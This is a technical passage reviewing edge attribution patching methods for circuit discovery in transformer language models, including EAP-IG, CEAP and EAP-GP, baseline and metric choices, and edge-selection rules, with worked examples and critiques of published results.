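Marks and colleagues give the most direct reason to interpolate activations. They compared estimated and exact effects for individual features in Pythia-70M, using subject–verb agreement sentences with a relative clause. A single gradient was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Interpolating activations over ten steps improved those estimates significantly. The first MLP is also where plain EAP missed the crucial edge in GPT-2 small. However, this evidence concerns nodes, and the paper's edge scores still rely on one gradient.

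For edges, Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of the circuits each variant found on their six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG-inputs did roughly as well as EAP-IG-activations, and better than AutoCircuit's version on every task except IOI. They claim in the introduction to the appendix that EAP-IG-inputs outperforms the other variants, but the results support only a tie with EAP-IG-activations. A tie is still a good argument for EAP-IG-inputs because it takes less compute.

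The tie is less surprising because the faithfulness test corrupts most of the model, often 98% of its edges. Activation interpolation leaves nearly all of the model clean, so its extra accuracy applies to conditions quite unlike the test's. AutoCircuit's path ends with every edge corrupted, but that includes the circuit's own edges. AutoCircuit's poorer results might come from the penalty on long routes, though nobody has tested this. *MIB* has since benchmarked circuit-finding methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

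CEAP has no clear advantage in faithfulness. In GPT-2 XL, its circuits reached a given faithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the SVA sentence patterns, but the results on IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that corrupting the excluded edges moves the model off the path on which either method computed its scores. The resulting errors are hard to measure and may be larger than the difference between the two methods.

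### CEAP's resampling test

The case for CEAP rests instead on repeatability. If a circuit describes a mechanism in the model, a new sample of prompts from the same source should produce much the same circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, on SVA, IOI and Greater-Than.

For each task, they generated about 10,000 prompt pairs and drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement. They ran both methods on each sample, treating each sentence pattern separately because different patterns use different circuits. They then compared the four circuits of a given size using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two 1,000-edge circuits with 800 edges in common have an index of 800 / 1,200, or 0.67. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation over the six possible pairs of circuits.

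CEAP's overlap was higher than or similar to EAP-IG's in all these settings. A method could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same edges for every task, so Wu and colleagues also checked faithfulness and found that the two methods were comparable. CEAP's greater stability therefore does not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

The spread of the six values understates the uncertainty because the pairs are not independent. Each circuit appears in three of them, so one unusual sample would affect half the comparisons. The consistency across four models and three tasks is stronger evidence than any single error bar.

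The reason CEAP is more stable is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the principle behind the theorem and call EAP-IG a "noisy version" of CEAP. But the theorem is about ranking components correctly on a given pair of prompts, and an incorrect ranking can still be stable. In the a² example, EAP-IG-inputs would give 0.67 and reverse the order on every sample. The theorem would explain the result only if EAP-IG's errors varied from prompt to prompt, for instance because activations speed up at different points on the path. That is plausible, but the experiment measures only how much the circuits overlap and does not isolate this cause.

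## Paths that adapt to the model: EAP-GP

CEAP keeps EAP-IG's straight path between the two prompts but changes how much each gradient counts. EAP with GradPath (EAP-GP), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, counts every gradient equally and uses the model's gradients to choose the path's points. It aims to avoid stretches where the metric is flat.

### The saturation argument

On IOI, Zhang and colleagues plotted the gradient at one edge's receiving node along EAP-IG's straight path. The gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They conclude that averaging over these stretches makes the edge's score unreliable and the resulting circuit less faithful.

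This does not follow if the average is accurate. Suppose an activation falls by 1 at a constant rate, and the metric has a slope of 1 in the middle three fifths of the path and 0 in the first and last fifths. The metric then falls by 0.6. The slopes at the midpoints of the five fifths are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.6, so the score is −0.6 and matches the change in the metric. The zeros belong in the average because the metric does not change in those parts of the path. Leaving them out would give a score of −1.

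The samples wasted on flat stretches are unlikely to explain EAP-IG's poor results on IOI. They leave only three of the five points to capture any variation in the middle, but extra steps would solve that problem, and Hanna and colleagues found that IOI circuits were about equally faithful with anything from 3 to 50 steps.

A flat stretch can distort a score in two ways. The first is the problem CEAP addresses, where an activation makes much of its total change while the metric is flat. The second comes from image attribution. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) followed one image's path from a black baseline and found that the prediction barely changed over the last 70% of it, although the gradient stayed large, because the gradient pointed across the path instead of along it. Individual pixels can then pick up positive and negative scores that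 cancel in the total but remain as noise in the attribution map.

Zhang and colleagues define saturation differently, as a gradient close to zero. Such a gradient adds almost nothing to any score, so their plot does not show that EAP-IG has the noise problem found in images.

### How GradPath chooses its points

The construction closely follows one of the same name, GradPath, that *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) introduced to explain image classifiers. To apply it to an edge, let p be a trial value for u's output and G(p) the model's output on the clean prompt when u's output is set to p. The path starts at p(0) = z(u), and each step works as follows.

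1. Measure the squared distance between G(p(j)) and the output for the corrupted activation, G(z′(u)).
2. Compute g(j), the gradient of this distance with respect to p(j).
3. Divide the gradient by its length and move in the opposite direction: p(j+1) = p(j) − g(j)/|g(j)|.

After k steps, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average gradient at v's input over p(1), …, p(k)

The path therefore moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the corrupted output. Zhang and colleagues use five steps. They write that EAP-GP with one step is the same as EAP, but this is true only if the average includes the starting point p(0), which their formula leaves out.

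It is also unclear which activations the path changes. The formulas change u's output, so each group of nodes would need its own path, as in EAP-IG-activations. In GPT-2 small, that would take almost 50 times the compute of five-step EAP-IG. A single path through the input embeddings would take about twice the compute of EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues report runtimes nearly five times those of EAP-IG, which match neither reading. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and testing circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) start the path at the clean embeddings and say it takes roughly twice the compute of EAP-IG.

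### The path may not reach the corrupted activation

Zhang and colleagues state that the path ends at the corrupted activation, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this. Every step has a length of 1, however far away the corrupted activation is. For example, suppose a model's output is a single activation a, with a corrupted value of 0. If a starts at 10, five steps take it to 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, which is only halfway. If it starts at 3.5, five steps take it to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and further steps would keep alternating between −0.5 and 0.5.

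More steps therefore make the path longer, whereas in EAP-IG they divide the same path more finely. This probably explains why faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps, in tests of 3 to 20 steps on IOI and Gender-Bias. They attribute the decline partly to steps growing near the target, where the gradient shrinks, because the update divides by the gradient's length. But the shrinking gradient is also the numerator, so each step still has length 1. A fixed step length is enough to cause the oscillation they describe.

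Even a path with well-chosen steps can miss its target, because it is built to match the model's output there rather than the activation. Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), starting at (3, 3) with (0, 0) as the target. Their path ends at (0, 1), where the function is 0, as it is at the target. They call (0, 0) a reference and use (0, 1) as the baseline. Their method also has an adjustable step size, which EAP-GP lacks.

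EAP-GP can also run into trouble at the start of the path. In the earlier example of min(a, 1) with a = 2, small changes in a do not affect the output, so the distance has a gradient of zero and the path has no direction to follow. EAP-GP's score is then undefined, whereas EAP-IG gives a fairly accurate one. In a real transformer the gradient is rarely exactly zero, but even a tiny gradient produces a full-length step, and the direction of that step may have little to do with the behaviour under study.

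### Equal weights on a curved path

Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. This estimate can be wrong if the activation changes at an uneven rate along the path. On a curved path, even the embeddings can change unevenly.

Suppose the metric is x² + y, with both variables equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either variable lowers the metric by 1. The path reduces x to 0 in its first half and y to 0 in its second. The gradient with respect to x is 2x, which averages 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, or 0.5 overall. The gradient with respect to y is always 1. Multiplying each average gradient by the variable's change of −1 gives scores of −0.5 for x and −1 for y. The scores add up to −1.5, but the metric falls by 2.

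EAP-GP therefore loses completeness even for edges that leave the embeddings, whereas EAP-IG keeps it there. Zhuo and Ge's method avoids the error by multiplying each gradient by its own step, which gives −1 for both variables in this example. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of weighting in CEAP, and it would also work on a curved path.

### Guided IG and geodesic paths

Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, adapts its path without this problem. It starts at the baseline and, at each step, moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, such as the lowest 10%, towards their values in the image. Pixels that have reached those values stay fixed, so the path always ends at the image. Guided IG leaves the steepest directions until last, unlike GradPath, which moves furthest along the directions where its distance gradient is steepest.

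Guided IG satisfies completeness but not linearity, the property that the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of their separate scores. For x × y with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both variables have equal gradients and move together, so each scores ½. For 2x, x scores 2 and y scores 0 on any path. Linearity would give x × y + 2x scores of 2.5 for x and 0.5 for y. But in the combined function, x has the larger gradient at the start, so Guided IG moves y first. Moving y has no effect while x is 0, so x scores 3 and y scores 0.

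Linearity is useful for circuits because a logit difference is one logit minus another. EAP-GP keeps linearity for such metrics because its path depends on the model's whole output and is the same for every metric.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Guided IG loses a different property, symmetry, which requires interchangeable features with equal values to get equal scores. However, it describes Guided IG as following the steepest gradients, when the method actually moves the features with the smallest gradients first. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that symmetry holds, because such features have equal gradients and so move together. Software that moves a fixed share of the pixels could still move one of two tied pixels without the other.

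Their experiments also show the risk of straying far from the straight line. For an ImageNet classifier, they measured how well the scores picked out the regions people had marked. Guided IG reached an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.655 for integrated gradients. On retina scans, Guided IG reached only 0.619, compared with 0.833 for integrated gradients. Forcing Guided IG's path through 20 points on the straight line, a constraint that EAP-GP lacks, raised its AUC on the scans to 0.863.

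Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also replace the straight-line path when attributing predictions to input features. They use the model's derivatives to define distances between inputs, then integrate gradients along geodesics, which are locally the shortest paths under that measure of distance.

### Results on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared EAP-GP with EAP and five-step EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, medium and XL, on the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues had used. Their headline result is for IOI in GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed, which leaves about 812. EAP-GP's circuit had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. The computation took 232.5 seconds for EAP-GP, 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. The conference abstract gives the largest improvement as 17.7%, which is the difference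 in percentage points between EAP-GP and EAP-IG here.

The next table shows faithfulness in GPT-2 small at this circuit size, and EAP-GP's lead over EAP-IG in all three models. The circuits in the two larger models keep about 2.4% of the edges.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP | Lead, small | Lead, medium | Lead, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 57% | 62% | 80% | +17.6 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| SVA | 76% | 85% | 96% | +11.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
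| Hypernymy | 46% | 56% | 67% | +11.6 | +9.7 | +4.9 |
| Capital–Country | 61% | 92% | 94% | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Gender-Bias | 90% | 91% | 91% | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Greater-Than | 96% | 99% | 99% | −0.5 | +3.9 | +0.5 |

The IOI figure comes from the circuit size where EAP-GP has its largest lead. With 1.9% of the edges, EAP-GP and EAP-IG are level at about 65%, and with 1.0% or 1.3%, EAP-IG is slightly ahead. This is the opposite of the trend in the paper's text, according to which EAP-GP's advantage grows as circuits get smaller. The advantage does grow that way on SVA, where it reaches 22.8 points with 1% of the edges, more than the maximum given in the abstract.

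The results for Greater-Than are inconsistent. The paper's main table gives EAP-GP 99.8% and EAP-IG 97.6%, but the appendix gives 98.98% and 99.45% for the same size, which reverses their ranking. Across all sizes and tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP scores higher in 34 of 42 comparisons, but many of the differences are below one point and the tables have no error bars. The most consistent evidence for EAP-GP is on Hypernymy, where it leads at every size in all three models.

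EAP-GP recovered the nodes and edges of the hand-found Greater-Than circuit better than the other methods did. For the IOI circuit, the three methods followed similar curves, though EAP-GP did worse at first.

These gains could come from avoiding flat stretches, but the experiments do not test that explanation. EAP-GP also takes gradients at different points, may stop short of the corrupted activation, and weights the gradients differently from a true path integral. Running it with the correct weights, or with a step size that brings it to the corrupted activation, would help separate these effects. A comparison at equal runtime would also be fairer, since EAP-IG could take about 23 steps in the time EAP-GP takes for five. However, extra steps seem to help little on IOI.

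### Tests by other researchers

Later tests have not reproduced the advantage. Seth and colleagues ran all three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, scoring whole nodes instead of edges. When they patched everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, all three scored 1.00. When they set the excluded components to zero, EAP scored 0.88, EAP-IG 0.70 and EAP-GP 0.22. EAP-GP did recover 10 of the 15 heads in their reference list, one more than the others. They used a single random seed and do not present the results as a general ranking. They recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library.

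*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares edge circuits in a standard model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. It reports the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. On IOI, EAP-IG scored 0.87 in the standard model and 0.60 in the robust one, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. A negative area means the circuits did worse overall than the corrupted run. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG led by 0.10 in the standard model and 0.56 in the robust one. The methods ranked the same whether edges were selected greedily, so that they stay connected, or by highest score.

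The paper draws no firm conclusion about EAP-GP from these scores because its implementation of the method may have a bug. Scores this far below zero do suggest something went wrong, but the method's fixed step length could also be the cause. Five unit-length steps may overshoot the corrupted activation or fall short of it, depending on the scale of the activations, which can differ between models.

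## The choice of baseline and metric

All the methods so far compare the clean run with a baseline. The baseline sets the activation difference z′(u) − z(u) that appears in the scores, and it fixes one end of the path along which some methods average gradients. The usual baseline is a matched corrupted prompt, but researchers also use mean activations, zeros and learned constants, and each choice can produce a different circuit.

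### Four baselines

Let c(u) be the value that replaces u's output. The EAP score is then

score(u → v) = (c(u) − z(u)) · g(v)

The gradient comes from the clean run, so changing the baseline changes only the first factor. Suppose u outputs (5, 2) on the clean prompt and the gradient at v's input is (0.2, 0.5).

| Baseline | What replaces u's output | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | its output on the matched prompt | (5, 0) | −1.0 |
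| Mean | its average output over many prompts | (4, 1) | −0.7 |
| Zero | a vector of zeros | (0, 0) | −2.0 |
| Learned constant | the fixed vector that harms the model's output least | (5, 1) | −0.5 |

The first coordinate is 5 on both prompts, so it can't explain why their answers differ, yet it contributes half of the zero-baseline score. An edge that scored −1.5 under every baseline would rank below this one with the zero baseline and above it with the other three.

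Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing an activation can harm a model: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information or a value that conflicts with the rest of the network. They propose "optimal ablation", which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals on average. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage, because the average loss over random replacements is never lower than the loss from the best constant.

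On IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component with a learned constant raised the loss 11% as much as zeroing it did, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from spoofing. Importance rankings from learned constants were the closest to those from corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for means and 0.59 for zeros. These results come from exact ablations of whole heads and MLPs, so they don't show how well the baselines work with EAP's linear estimates.

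When a method averages gradients, the baseline also determines the path over which it averages them. In the earlier example of min(a, 1), the metric drops by 1 as a falls from 2 to 0. If the baseline is instead a mean of 1, the metric stays constant as a falls from 2 to 1, so both the exact effect and the path average are 0. More steps would not help, because the path never reaches values below 1, where the metric changes. Means also pose a practical problem for EAP-IG-inputs, which needs input embeddings to start from, because a separate average for each node does not generally correspond to any input.

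### How the corrupted name changes the question

Even with corrupted prompts, there are several ways to build the pair. *MIB* provides eight corrupted versions of each IOI sentence. The table shows four of them for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted sentence | Answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
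| Mary, John … Sally | none | no name repeats | the first two names |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | which name repeats | the first two names; one name repeats |
| Anna, Paul … Paul | Anna | all the names | the second name repeats |
| John, Mary … John | Mary | the order of the first two names | the repeated name and the answer |

An edge can have a nonzero score only if u's output differs between the two prompts. In the first two versions, the sentences are identical up to the name of the giver. GPT-2's attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so all activations before that name are identical too.

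Using "Sally" as the corrupted name hides part of the known mechanism. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes heads that act at the word after the first "John" and record which name came just before it. Later heads use this record to detect the repetition. The record is the same in both runs, so it scores zero however accurate the gradient is. Changing all the names would reveal it, but a head that signals only that the second name repeats would then have the same output on both prompts, and its edges would score zero.

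The baseline also changes the total effect to be explained. The logit difference falls from 3.80 to about zero with "Sally", and should become negative when Mary is the giver. If only the first two names swap places, the answer is still "Mary" and the metric should barely change. Normalised faithfulness would then be useless because it divides by this near-zero total change, though edges that carry the order of the names could still have large scores that cancel out.

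*MIB* uses the "Sally" version for its circuit tests and notes that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent". A circuit found this way mainly explains how the model uses the repeated name to choose between two candidates. It may leave out the edges that make "Mary" and "John" candidates, because both names appear in both prompts.

*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid this dependence by searching without corrupted prompts. It takes gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases, then scores heads and MLP weight matrices by how much they contribute to the directions the gradients share. It reports results comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. However, its test replaces the selected components' activations with corrupted ones, so the choice of corrupted prompt still affects the evaluation.

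### Baselines compared in MIB

*MIB* ran plain EAP with three of the four baselines. The next table gives the gap between the faithfulness of each method's circuits and 1, the full model's value, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Zero is best, and scoring edges at random gives about 0.7.

| Task and model | Corrupted prompts | Means | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
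| IOI, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 0.06 | 0.25 | not run |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 0.11 | 0.28 | not run |

Corrupted prompts scored best in all eleven combinations of task and model on the public test set. On the private test set, they scored best in nine and were 0.01 below the best score in the other two.

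This comparison favours corrupted prompts, because *MIB* also used them to fill the excluded edges when it tested the circuits. *MIB* gives this match between search and test as one reason for the result. The mean baseline selects edges that matter when average values replace the rest, but the test replaces the rest with values from corrupted prompts. A fairer comparison would test the circuits from each baseline under all the baselines.

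*MIB* also has a test that does not ablate the circuit. It uses a small transformer trained to perform IOI with a known set of edges, and measures how well each method ranks those edges above the others. The order of the baselines reversed on this test, with EAP reaching an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.73 with corrupted prompts, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with learned constants. One possible reason is that, with means, edges can get nonzero scores at positions before the changed name, where a corrupted prompt gives a difference of zero.

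The reversal, a gap of 0.05, is only weak evidence that mean baselines are better, because exact patching with corrupted prompts scored 0.28 on the same model, below the 0.44 for random scores. *MIB* used fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain part of its low score.

Matching the baseline to the test doesn't guarantee a good circuit. One of *MIB*'s measures gives higher scores to circuits that preserve or exceed the model's performance. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, where the test used corrupted prompts, EAP scored 0.26 with corrupted prompts as the baseline, 0.71 with means and 0.70 with learned constants. EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.63 with corrupted prompts, so EAP's single gradient was probably the main problem.

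The results for learned constants provide little evidence about optimal ablation as Li and Janson designed it. Li and Janson learn the constants together with the choice of edges, whereas *MIB* learned a constant for each component before the search. Learned constants are also attractive because they do little harm when the model runs with them. EAP loses this benefit because it never runs the model with them and only extrapolates from the slope at the clean output.

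Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and which token positions to include. No two of the earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit together with a stated patching setting, so that it is clear what the score measures.

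### Matched and mismatched baselines in FlyHack

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied the effect of the baseline separately from how edges work together in a circuit. Dhawan intervened on every connection of a model, one at a time, and compared the exact effects with attribution scores computed for the same baseline or a different one.

The model, flyvis, is a recurrent network that estimates motion from video. Its wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system, with 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection. Dhawan studied two behaviours in ten trained versions of the model, the response to a moving striped pattern and the reversed response to a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap as it moves. Each intervention either removed one connection's current or replaced it with an average from other videos or with the current recorded during the other behaviour.

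In this model, the EAP score for a zero baseline is the value the connection carries on the clean input, multiplied by the gradient. For any other baseline, EAP subtracts the replacement value from the clean value before multiplying. The next table compares the scores with the exact effects, averaged over the ten models.

| Baseline for EAP | Baseline for exact effects | Rank correlation, first behaviour | Rank correlation, second behaviour | Top 20 connections found |
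|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| zero | mean | 0.19 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| mean | mean | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.1 |
| zero | other behaviour | 0.28 | −0.03 | 9.6 |
| other behaviour | other behaviour | 0.81 | 0.76 | 11.4 |

A mismatched baseline almost eliminated the agreement across all 604 connections, but it affected the top of the ranking less. EAP computed with a zero baseline still found about half of the 20 most important connections under the other two baselines. A mismatched baseline may therefore be tolerable if the goal is only to shortlist candidates, but the sizes of the scores are meaningful only for the baseline used to compute them.

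The exact effects also depended on the baseline. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three baselines. A better gradient approximation could not remove this disagreement, because the exact effects involve no approximation.

When the attribution and the exact test both used the mean baseline, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.39 with the test, compared with 0.57 for EAP's single gradient. Dhawan's integration path replaced all 604 connections together, whereas the exact test replaced one at a time and left the rest intact. A path can therefore use the same baseline as an intervention and still measure something different, as with AutoCircuit's masks.

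Dhawan also found that a mean can leak information. When the averages came from the same video as the test, a search found small sets of connections (median size 4.5) that seemed to reproduce the model's responses in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had supplied the information the circuit was supposed to compute. A similar problem could arise in a language model if the prompts used for the mean share an answer or a sentence pattern. In IOI, for example, an average over ordinary prompts can still give later nodes the information that some name repeats.

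These figures may not hold for language models. Flyvis has no attention heads, and each of its connection classes is a single strength shared by many neurons, whereas an edge in GPT-2 carries a 768-number vector. EAP's matched scores were also much more accurate in Flyvis than on the Docstring task, where they explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects. In six of the ten models, the second behaviour was at most about 2% as strong as the first, which makes some of its normalised effects unstable. Changing the baseline still changes the activation difference in a language model, and therefore the effect that EAP estimates.

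### How the metric weights the path

The choice of metric interacts with the path too. Suppose only two answers matter, and let d be the difference between their logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of any metric that depends only on d is

(slope of the metric with respect to d) × (gradient of d)

Plain EAP takes one gradient per prompt pair, so switching from logit difference to probability difference multiplies all of that pair's edge scores by the same factor and keeps their order. The switch can still change the final ranking of edges over all pairs, because it gives less weight to pairs on which the model is confident.

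In EAP-IG, the slope differs from step to step, so the metric also determines how much weight each point on the path gets. Suppose d rises evenly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 3.80 on the clean one. The table shows each step's share of the total weight in five-step EAP-IG.

| Metric | α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
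| Probability difference | 42% | 29% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| KL divergence | 54% | 29% | 13% | 4% | 0% |

The model is already confident near the clean prompt, so its probabilities barely respond to a change in d. For KL divergence, the slope is the difference between the current and clean probabilities of the right answer. This difference is zero at the clean prompt, so plain EAP can't use the metric. EAP-IG can, but the clean step contributes nothing, and more than half of the weight falls on the blend closest to the corrupted prompt. KL scores are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompt and of sample points along the path.

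### EAP-IG with KL divergence

Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with both KL divergence and the task metric. KL divergence did particularly well on Hypernymy, where the 2,000-edge circuit described earlier matched the full model's average probability difference of 0.21, while EAP's reached only about 0.07. On SVA, removing disconnected nodes left 970 of the 1,000 edges selected with KL divergence, compared with 916 for the task metric. When Hanna and colleagues later needed the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness for each task, they used one found by either exact patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence.

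Hanna and colleagues suspect that the Hypernymy circuit omits heads that work against the right answer, and a high faithfulness score can't rule this out. Suppose a circuit leaves out edges that together raise the probability difference by 0.05 and others that together lower it by 0.05. If the effects are additive, its faithfulness is still 1, although it lacks parts of the mechanism that work for and against the right answer.

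The selection rule ranks edges by absolute score, so it does not specifically exclude the opposing edges. Hanna and colleagues do not establish that the circuit lacks them. The probability difference alone is not enough to determine this, but one could check by looking in the circuit for the opposing heads that exact patching identifies, or by comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's.

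In 2026, Wu and colleagues saw infinite KL divergences in Pythia-160M. Each term of the divergence contains log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is infinite if Q(t) is zero and P(t) is not. Softmax never gives exactly zero in theory, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a token whose logit is more than about 103 below the highest one. Wu and colleagues report that both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic can produce zero probabilities. They call KL divergence restrictive for this reason and present only results for logit and probability differences in their main paper.

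The problem comes from how the program computes the divergence, not from the metric itself. Software can avoid rounding probabilities to zero by calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits, and the gradient Q(t) − P(t) is finite in any case. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusions with KL as with their other metrics.

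## From edge scores to a circuit

Scoring every edge produces a ranking, but a circuit must also connect the embeddings to the logits, and the highest-scoring edges may not form a complete path between them. The same scores can therefore produce circuits that differ greatly in faithfulness, depending on the rule for selecting edges.

### Top-n selection

The simplest rule, which Syed and colleagues used, keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores. It depends only on the ranking of the scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this as the reason EAP can recover known circuits even though its scores match exact effects poorly.

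Errors then matter mainly near the cut-off. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang compared each method's top-ranked attention heads with the 20 that exact patching ranks highest. Attribution patching found 19 of these, and a version with a second-order correction found all 20.

Top-n selection ignores how the edges connect. It can leave a node "childless", with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, or "parentless", with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Hanna and colleagues prune both kinds repeatedly until every remaining node (apart from the embeddings and the logits) has a parent and a child. This pruning left EAP's small circuits for subject–verb agreement empty.

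Childless nodes are common because a node can receive one strong edge and pass its effect on through several weaker ones. An example graph has embeddings E, first-layer heads A and B, a second-layer head C, and logits L. Here a positive score means that the edge supports the clean answer.

| Edge | E→B | B→C | E→A | C→L | A→L | A→C | B→L | E→C | E→L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 14 | 12 | −10 | 9 | −6 | −4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

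E→B, B→C and E→A have the three largest absolute scores. They form no path to L, so pruning removes all three. Keeping four edges adds C→L, which completes the path E→B→C→L, but A still has no outgoing edge, so pruning removes E→A.

### The greedy algorithm

Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with only the logits.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
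3. Add the edge on this list with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

In the example, only edges into L are available at first, so the algorithm picks C→L. This makes the edges into C available, and it picks B→C and then E→B.

| Edges allowed | Top-n adds | Left after pruning | Greedy adds | Left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
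| 1 | E→B | 0 | C→L | 0 |
| 2 | B→C | 0 | B→C | 0 |
| 3 | E→A | 0 | E→B | 3 |
| 4 | C→L | 3 | A→L | 3 |
| 5 | A→L | 5 | E→A | 5 |

With three edges, the greedy circuit is a complete path, while the top-n circuit is empty. With five, the two rules agree.

The greedy rule never leaves a childless node, because it adds only nodes that feed something already in the circuit. But it can leave a parentless one, as the fourth row shows. Starting from the embeddings would avoid parentless nodes but could leave childless ones. Hanna and colleagues chose the greedy rule because it gave more faithful circuits than top-n, but EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement had many parentless heads under either rule. A better search could not make up for the low score of the edge into the first MLP.

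Pruning also complicates comparisons between methods, because two circuits that nominally have 1,000 edges each can differ in size by a hundred edges or more when researchers test them.

### Edges that work against the answer

Both rules above use absolute scores, so they keep edges with large scores whether those edges help or hurt the clean answer. The alternative is to rank edges by signed score and take the most positive first.

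To see the difference, suppose all the nodes in the example are linear and the metric is 0 on the corrupted prompt. A circuit's metric is then the sum of the effects of its complete paths. The path through B and C contributes 12, the path from B directly to L contributes 2, and the two paths from E that avoid A and B contribute 1 each. The two paths through A contribute −6 and −4, so the full model's metric is 6.

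| Circuit | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 edges, greedy | 12 | 2.00 |
| 5 edges, absolute scores | 6 | 1.00 |
| 6 edges, absolute scores | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 edges, signed scores | 15 | 2.50 |
| 6 edges, signed scores | 16 | 2.67 |
| all 9 edges | 6 | 1.00 |

Signed selection leaves out head A, so its circuits do the task better than the full model. Absolute selection includes A and describes the mechanism more completely. But its five-edge circuit has a faithfulness of exactly 1 only because the omitted paths happen to cancel, and adding one more genuine edge lowers the score to 0.33.

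Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score for this reason, so that a circuit can include components such as the negative heads in IOI.

*MIB* has a separate measure for each goal. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, and 0 is best. The benchmark's software ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so one set of scores produces two different series of circuits.

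### Changing only the selection rule

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team's entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of selection well because it kept the EAP-IG scores and tested three changes to the steps after scoring.

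Their bootstrap filter removes edges whose scores have an unstable sign. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had positive scores on some of ten data samples and negative scores on others. The filter draws ten datasets from the training data with replacement, scores every edge on each, and computes a confidence interval around each edge's mean score. It keeps an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side. The interval is the mean ± 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's scores across the ten datasets. But σ already measures the uncertainty in an edge's average score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval too narrow. The nominal 95% interval is closer to a 46% interval, which makes the filter more lenient than it appears.

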